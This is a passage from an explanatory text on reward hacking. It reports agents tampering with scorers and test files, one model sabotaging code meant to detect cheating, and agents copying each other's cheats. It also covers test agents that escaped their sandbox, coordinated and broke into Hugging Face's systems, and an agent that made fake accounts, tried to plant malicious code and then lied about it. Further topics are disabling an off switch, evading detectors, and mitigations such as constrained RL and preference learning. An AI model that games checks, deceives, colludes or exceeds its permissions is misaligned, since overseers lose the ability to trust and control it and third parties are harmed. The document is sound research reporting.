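The company would want the correct function or the note, but both score 0. The exception and the list both get full marks, although the exception gives passengers one wrong time and the list is useless for any other trip. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks on which agents can easily take such shortcuts, by writing the tests' answers into the program or editing the test files.

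Training on the faulty test would encourage the exception even if the agent rarely tried it. Suppose the agent makes ten attempts, nine with a correct function and one with the exception. The average score, used as the baseline, is 0.1. The exception scores 0.9 above it and each correct function scores 0.1 below it, so the update makes the exception more likely. If someone corrected the typing error, the nine correct functions would score 1 and the exception 0, and the same update would discourage the exception just as strongly.

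### The 2025 studies

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. On the research-engineering tasks, o3 could usually see the code that calculated its score. In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the answer the scoring code had already worked out, submitted that, and stopped the scorer from timing the run properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

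The vehicle in the park had no information about what its designers would have wanted. The model could state what the user wanted but cheated anyway, so explaining the mission more fully might not have helped.

Later that year, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how rewarding a model for cheating affects its other behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those methods worked. Once the model cheated regularly, it also behaved worse on unrelated tasks. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. If the instructions during training said that shortcuts were acceptable, the model still cheated, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.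 An agent trained only on a boat-racing game could not have shown this effect, because it depends on what the model has learned from text about the meaning of cheating.

Since then, some models have started cheating much less on ordinary tasks, but the worst cases have become far more serious. In 2025 the typical shortcut involved something inside the task, such as a test file or a timer. NIST, the US standards agency, also found agents looking up information about a task that would not be available in the situation the test was meant to imitate. By July 2026 agents were attacking outside organisations' systems during tests.

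### Current rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

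| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

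Capable models evidently don't have to cheat often. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, though the tracker has no information on how this was achieved. The ranking of the best models is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be due to chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

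Leading models also cheat in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests whose rules banned certain actions. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. They were less candid than o3, with its ten out of ten, though METR and AISI asked different questions about different tasks.

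Every such rate also depends on detecting the cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared three methods: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) instead builds tasks around shortcuts that software can detect.

All these tests offer agents an opportunity to cheat, so they don't measure how often cheating happens in everyday use. The evidence on everyday use is poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and labels 6.0% of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them. Because people rarely post about an agent that did its job, the 6.0% can't be converted into a share of tasks.

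### Copying a teammate's cheat

Testing agents one at a time can miss cheating that appears only in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent. The tasks, like the railway example, were programming problems with one wrong answer in the visible tests, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

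In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most records labelled each submission "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
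|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the group where 44% cheated, the agents had not seen anyone else cheat. They had only read a sentence explaining how the check worked. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases. Describing the proxy was enough to make nearly half the agents break a rule that was still in their instructions.

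Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show agents a method that works. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents still copied, and most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". This supports the second explanation, since a working method is useful to an agent that can't pass honestly, whatever the label.

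With a single accepted cheat in the record, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. For gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

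A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one the record listed as accepted.

The habit can also carry over to new work. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

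Vaid then planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, and none of the work was labelled. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

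The models' weights stayed fixed throughout. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour because of what they had read minutes earlier, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle learned to circle because circling repeatedly earned it reward. The experiments cover a narrow situation. About four fifths of the agents used the same model, and in most experiments the first cheat came from Vaid rather than from an agent. The tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and an agent has less reason to copy a cheat when it can pass honestly.

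### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

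OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using weaker safeguards than it has in its products. In each task, an agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

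In its first public account, in July, OpenAI described models searching for secret information that would let them cheat. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read a published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents could have submitted their flags for full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

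The boat in the lagoon circled because circling earned points, but these agents, like those in the reward-seeking experiments, acted on a belief about the scorer, and the belief was false. Designers who consider only the behaviour their score actually rewards would not have predicted this attack.

A badly specified mission was part of the cause. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw they named could not be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Like the railway company's agent, agents given an impossible task had no honest way to pass. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up among the causes.

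However, the limits of the mission were clear enough to at least some of the agents. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then continued "Yet goal solution."

There is also evidence that training rewarded this kind of conduct. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, and found that agents had searched increasingly often for hidden files and evaluation code and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI writes that this "may have contributed". Unauthorised messages between agents had also become more common during training, which OpenAI attributes to exercises that allowed agents to work together.

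Other causes had little to do with the mission or the reward. Agents adopted goals from one another, much as Vaid's agents copied code. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to proceed, giving it a six-minute deadline. People also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how important these findings were.

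It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests with solvable tasks, or with a model whose training had not reinforced the searching. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not check its claims about training. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the tested agents also disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

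### The attack on a software project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a second case from the same month. AISI was testing agents' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs of seven models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Semafor reports that the model created fake accounts to urge a developer to accept the code, then told people it had been an innocent mistake. OpenAI acknowledges two less serious unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack.

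Semafor points out that AISI was testing the agents on attacking, so in that sense the agents did what AISI had asked. The mission's boundaries may have been unclear. A model attacking simulated targets might treat the software project and its developer as part of the simulation too.

Unclear boundaries may not be the whole explanation, though. In AISI's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules and still made exceptions to them. The lie about an innocent mistake also went against Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave. Semafor quotes the document as saying that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". So a clearer mission might not have been enough to prevent the attack.

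Training that rewarded completing similar tasks is another possible cause. OpenAI's evidence about its own training makes this plausible for Claude too, but that evidence comes from a different company's model.

In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Either the successor behaves better, or a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks poorly predicts what a model will do in a hacking test.

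## Can limits and penalties keep the agent to what was meant?

Written rules did not keep the agents in the hacking tests within bounds. Designers can also build limits into training by capping the harm an agent may do, penalising it for changing its surroundings, or keeping it close to behaviour that people already accept.

### A collision budget

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost at each step as well as a reward. The designers set a cap $c$ on the expected total cost, $D(\pi)$, and the agent looks for the highest expected return among the policies that respect it:

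$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi) \le c$$

A common way to solve this is to train the agent on its reward minus $\lambda$ (lambda) times its cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent's cost is above the cap and falls while it is under the cap, but never goes below zero.

Suppose a vehicle can drive in three styles. Careful driving takes 12 minutes per trip and causes 1 collision per 100,000 trips. Normal driving takes 9 minutes and causes 4, and fast driving takes 7 minutes and causes 20. The designers allow 5 collisions per 100,000 trips. The multiplier is a penalty in minutes per collision. After each round of training, it rises by 500 minutes for every collision over the limit, or falls by 500 for every one under it.

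| Round | Price of a collision | Fast: minutes plus collision charge | Normal: minutes plus collision charge | Style chosen | Collisions per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | Fast | 20 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 8.5 | 9.3 | Fast | 20 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 10.0 | 9.6 | Normal | 4 |
| 4 | 14,500 | 9.9 | 9.58 | Normal | 4 |
| 9 | 12,000 | 9.4 | 9.48 | Fast | 20 |

Careful driving always comes to more than 12 minutes, so the agent never chooses it. If ties go to normal driving, the vehicle drives fast in one round out of sixteen, for an average of exactly 5 collisions. It uses the whole collision budget because the cap gives it no reason to stay below 5.

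With a fixed penalty of 15,000 minutes per collision, the vehicle would always drive normally. But if a new road cut the fast trip to 5 minutes, fast driving would come to 8 minutes including the penalty, so the vehicle would switch to it and cause 20 collisions per 100,000 trips. With a cap, the penalty would rise past 25,000 minutes and bring the average back to 5 collisions per 100,000 trips. A cap therefore holds the amount of harm constant, however much time that takes, whereas a fixed penalty only holds constant the number of minutes each collision counts for.

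Starting the penalty at zero also helps with a problem from the driving rewards, where an untrained agent that faces the full penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggested raising the penalty in steps, and here the measured collisions determine those steps.

### Rare disasters under an average cap

A cap on expected cost limits only the average. Suppose the cost is the number of people injured, and the cap is one injury per 20,000 trips. A vehicle that injures one person every 20,000 trips meets the cap, and so does one that injures nobody in 999,999 trips and 50 people in the next. Designers who consider the second vehicle much worse have to define the cost to reflect that, for instance by making it rise faster than the number of injuries.

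Rare disasters are also hard to measure. The second vehicle has about a 1% chance of showing its fault even once in 10,000 training trips. If the fault never appears, the vehicle's measured cost is zero, so the multiplier falls.

Making the penalty larger may not help, as *TAP* (2026) explains for a popular method for training language-model agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to a standard spread. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth breaks a safety rule and earns $-1$. After rescaling, the eighth counts as $-2.65$ and the others as $+0.38$. Both numbers would be the same if the penalty were eight times as large. In groups where nothing goes wrong, attempts that skip checking do slightly better than those that check first, so training discourages checking. When the researchers made the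 negative rewards four or eight times larger, most runs in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agent still rarely checked. The method *TAP* proposes gives more weight to the harmful attempts.

### Capping risk in traffic

Li and Okhrin assign their driving agent a cost for risk as well as for crashes, so even a near miss produces a cost. The cost is still close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. The agent therefore stores past moments and learns more often from those where its predictions of the reward or the cost were badly wrong.

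Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The table shows the average risk the agents imposed on other road users in the 75 test scenes.

| Training | Cap of 1.0 | Cap of 0.75 | Cap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| Cap, without the extra replay | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| Cap, without a memory of recent moments | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 |
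| Cost as a fixed penalty, no cap | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Reward alone | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

Even the fixed penalty cut the risk by more than half. A cap consistently did better than the penalty only in the full method. Without the replay or the memory, the tightest cap gave a worse result than the loosest. In Li and Okhrin's plotted training runs, which used a cap of 1.0, only the full method kept its cost under the cap, so setting a limit doesn't ensure that an algorithm will stay within it.

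The comparison includes only one version of the fixed penalty, and a heavier one might have done better. The results also vary a good deal, and the lowest figure, 0.071, has a reported spread of 0.074.

Li and Okhrin also trained agents whose cost covered only the risk to their own vehicle. With a fixed penalty, such an agent imposed a risk of 0.164 on others, only slightly more than the 0.158 imposed by the agent whose cost covered everyone. Avoiding a collision to protect the car also protects the other party. This works only where their interests coincide, and in a collision between a heavy car and a cyclist, the cyclist is at greater risk.

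### The rug and the bin

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a penalty in a grid small enough to account for every piece of dirt. A robot moves around 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward uses a sensor's count of squares that don't look dirty. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

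A deep Q-network trained on the sensor's reading covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 1 for each use of the rug, and another of 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt when time ran out. The retrained robot never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches.

Osei calls this constrained reinforcement learning, but the multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so it was a fixed penalty. Unlike the first robot, this one also trained on demonstrations of proper cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. The penalty discouraged hiding dirt, but the robot apparently needed the demonstrations to learn the long sequence of steps that earns reward by cleaning properly.

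Osei proves that in this grid the gain in proxy reward over a run always equals the true reward plus the cost. This is because every patch that stops looking dirty has either reached the bin, gone under a rug, or stayed in the robot's hands, and each of the last two adds 1 to the cost. The retrained robot gained 3 on the proxy, made up of 2 in true reward and 1 in cost. The cost came from a patch that it had picked up but still not delivered by the end of the run, which is one of the two tricks the penalty was meant to stop.

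A hard limit could end every run after $K$ such tricks, or block the actions that lead to them. By the same equation, the true reward could then never fall more than $K$ below the gain in proxy reward. This bound would hold in every run, whereas a cap on expected cost allows bad runs as long as good ones offset them. Osei did not train this version. The guarantee also requires a complete list of tricks, which is possible in an environment with six actions and four patches of dirt but not in a city.

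### Charging for side effects

Some researchers have tried to penalise damage without listing what might be damaged. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. They want a penalty that makes the agent go round the vase but still lets a cooking robot break eggs for an omelette.

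Their idea is to charge the agent for closing off possibilities. The penalty compares the present state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

In the simplest version, $\text{reach}(x, s)$ is 1 if the agent can still get from state $x$ to state $s$, and 0 if it can't. The sum covers all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, so the penalty is the share of states that the agent has put out of reach. The agent's reward at each step is its ordinary reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty.

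In a grid with two rows of three squares, A and B are the ends of the top row and the vase is between them. There are 11 possible states, because the vehicle can be on any of five squares with the vase whole or any of six with it broken. Breaking the vase makes the first five states permanently unreachable, so the penalty is $5/11$, or about 0.45. The straight path takes two steps and the way round takes four. With a reward of $-1$ per step and $\beta = 5$, driving through the vase earns $-2 - 2.27 = -4.27$ and going round earns $-4$. The vehicle therefore goes round, although its reward has no term for vases. If the task were to make an omelette, a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

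In experiments on small grids, this penalty also stopped the agent from taking a short cut by pushing a box into a corner. But the researchers chose $\beta$ from values between 0.1 and 300 by checking which gave the best hidden score, which stood for the true reward, and designers of a real vehicle have no such score to check.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead measure lost possibilities with a set of extra reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue. They penalise any action that changes how well the agent could do on these functions. Spilling paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The extra reward functions can be random, and in one puzzle five of them were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports their guess that being able to achieve one goal usually goes along with being able to achieve others,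 including the goal the designers failed to write down.

Both methods are hard to scale up. The exact version of the reachability penalty compares all pairs of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled the random-reward method to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With only one extra random reward, the agent finished its task and avoided many of the side effects.

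### Where side-effect penalties fail

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on its baseline, the state of the world used for comparison. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, even changes that other people want. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt so that it would break.

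Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but creates others. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

The penalty can also miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can disable its off switch up to two steps before a shutdown. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty measures how much this differs from waiting one step and disabling it then, which is very little. At their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would give 250. The agent that learned without a model of its environment failed this test. Agents that can simulate several steps ahead can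 make the fuller comparison.

Penalties can also discourage useful change. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, because an agent that avoids shutdown gains such ability. But building a bridge also makes many goals easier to achieve, so an agent with this penalty has a reason not to build one. In their experiments, finishing the task ended the run and with it the ability to pursue any other goal. When the penalty's weight was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

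Neither penalty would reliably keep the vehicle out of the park. The designers object both to injuring walkers and to frightening people off the path, but only the injury is irreversible. Frightening people leaves every state as reachable as before, and five minutes later the park is as it was.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Designers can penalise unfamiliar behaviour without listing possible harms. They pick a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and reduce the proxy reward more the further the agent departs from it. Human drivers don't drive on footpaths, so a strong enough penalty would keep the vehicle off them even if nobody had thought of parks.

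The result depends on how the designers measure closeness. Chatbot developers usually compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing how often the policies visit each state. Small differences in action probabilities can add up to large differences in the time spent in a state. If human drivers who have stopped on a ramp have a 90% chance of staying put each second, they wait 10 seconds on average. Raising that chance by less than ten percentage points, to 99.9%, increases the average wait to almost 17 minutes.

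In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no measure based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In practice, they compare the states the two policies visit by training a second network to tell them apart, and they penalise the agent for states that the network can identify as the agent's.

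The table shows the true reward in three simulators, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Scores closer to zero are better. Both penalties use the chi-squared measure from the earlier theorem.

| Policy | Traffic | COVID-19 | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, held close in actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
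| Proxy, held close in states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. Keeping the agent's actions close to those of the reference policy brought no improvement on that policy for COVID-19 or insulin, but keeping both states and actions close brought an improvement in all three cases. However, these results are for the best penalty strength, which *Correlated Proxies* identified using the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which designers would have to estimate.

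The penalty also keeps the agent from improving much by doing something new. For traffic and insulin, the agent held close in states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward brought. For COVID-19 it achieved 11%. Part of that shortfall comes from the faulty proxy, but loosening the penalty to allow policies that depart further from past behaviour would also have allowed the harmful ones. A vehicle held close to past driving would avoid both the footpath and a tunnel that opened last week, because no driver in the records has used either. The designers can add the tunnel to the records only after somebody has driven through it.

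### Harms that nobody listed or detected

A cap or a penalty for a particular harm covers only what its designers thought of. *Correlated Proxies* says that constrained reinforcement learning merely shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. For example, the vehicle with a collision budget could drive through the park all day without hitting anyone and stay within its budget.

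Still, the shift can be worthwhile, because "no more than 5 collisions per 100,000 trips" is easier to state and check than the right number of minutes per collision. Designers can also add to the list as they learn. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates this for language models by finding new tricks during training and penalising them. In counselling and creative writing, the models could train for longer and gave better answers than models trained without the penalties. But the method can find a trick only after the model has started using it, which is much less acceptable when the trick is driving on a footpath than when it is writing bad prose.

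Penalties apply only to violations that someone or something detects. In the experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising the shortcuts a detector could recognise produced models that often took shortcuts it couldn't. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that if breaking a rule still increases the agent's reward after expected penalties, training can teach the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its designers want. On this argument, better monitoring helps, but more training can also make the agent better at evading it.

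## Can the agent learn the mission from people instead?

Some researchers have tried to make the agent infer what people want, either from the reward they wrote or from their judgements of its behaviour. This approach replaces a list of harms to penalise.

### The written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward as evidence about what its designers want in those situations, rather than as a definition of what they want in every situation.

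"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. Later, the robot's shortest route crosses lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward exactly as written drives through the lava.

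The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they considered:

$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps, and $J_{\text{true}}$ is its return under the true reward. $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At $\beta = 0$ she picks one at random, and at a high $\beta$ she nearly always picks one of the best. The robot considers many candidates for the true reward. For each candidate, it works out how likely Alice would have been to write the reward she wrote if that candidate were the true reward, and multiplies this by how plausible the candidate was beforehand.

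Suppose the training map offers a route over four squares of dirt and another over two squares of grass. Alice writes $-1$ for a dirt square and $-3$ for a grass square, which sends the robot over the dirt. The robot considers two possible true values for a grass square, $-3$ and $-1$. If the true value is $-3$, the dirt route is better, with a total of $-4$ against $-6$ for the grass. If it is $-1$, the grass route is better, with a total of $-2$ against $-4$ for the dirt. With $\beta = 1$ and one possible proxy for each route, the probability that Alice chooses the proxy that leads over the dirt is 88% in the first case and 12% in the second. If the robot initially considered both values equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 88% to $-3$.

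The same calculation leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw Alice's reward. On a map without lava, a reward with a huge lava penalty produces the same route as one with no penalty, so Alice was equally likely to write the reward she did whatever she thinks of lava.

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose that on a new map the straight route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, while the detour crosses five squares of dirt. Suppose also that the robot considers three values for lava equally likely.

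| Value of lava | Straight route | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 8 | −5 |
| 0 | −2 | −5 |
| −10 | −12 | −5 |
| Average | −2 | −5 |
| Worst case | −12 | −5 |

A robot that maximises the average of the candidate reward functions drives through the lava, because that average is a single reward function in which lava is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

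In their experiments on small maps, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided the lava when the reward was a direct function of the readings. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

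Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as carefully. The method can find the true reward only if something close to it is among the candidates, and the candidates they used were all simple weighted sums.

It also matters which situations the designers actually considered. If they had tested $-1$ per minute only on roads, the vehicle would treat the footpath through the park as unknown ground and stay off it. But if their test map included the park and nobody checked the vehicle's route, the method would count the drive along the footpath as evidence that the designers wanted it.

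An uncertain agent could also question its designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks its designer to compare reward functions, and chooses the questions it expects to learn the most from. This substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this to train agents without a written reward. A person watches two one- or two-second clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that fits these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Meanwhile, the person compares clips of the agent's latest behaviour, and the network keeps updating the reward function.

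The link between choices and rewards is the formula

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the sums of the learned rewards over each clip. If the sums are equal, the formula predicts an even split. A lead of one point gives the better clip a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way. The network adjusts its rewards to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means that even an enormous lead never predicts more than 95%.

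With 700 human comparisons, agents in simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents playing Atari games used 5,500 comparisons, and their results were more mixed. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task making the comparisons.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward for backflips by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. In the driving game Enduro, which awards points for passing other cars, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with them instead. It did so for much of the run, although changes in the background confused it.

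People have to keep making comparisons as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips had taught the network only part of the true reward.

### The hand in front of the camera

In another task, people watched a robot hand through a camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

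The network had correctly learned what the evaluators approved of, but the evaluators had misjudged what they saw, and more comparisons through the same camera would have reinforced the mistake.

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a confirmed reservation and approves, which rewards the break-in. Dragan also describes a study in which training on human feedback raised evaluators' ratings while actual performance fell, apparently because the work became harder to evaluate.

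### Mistaking a means for an end

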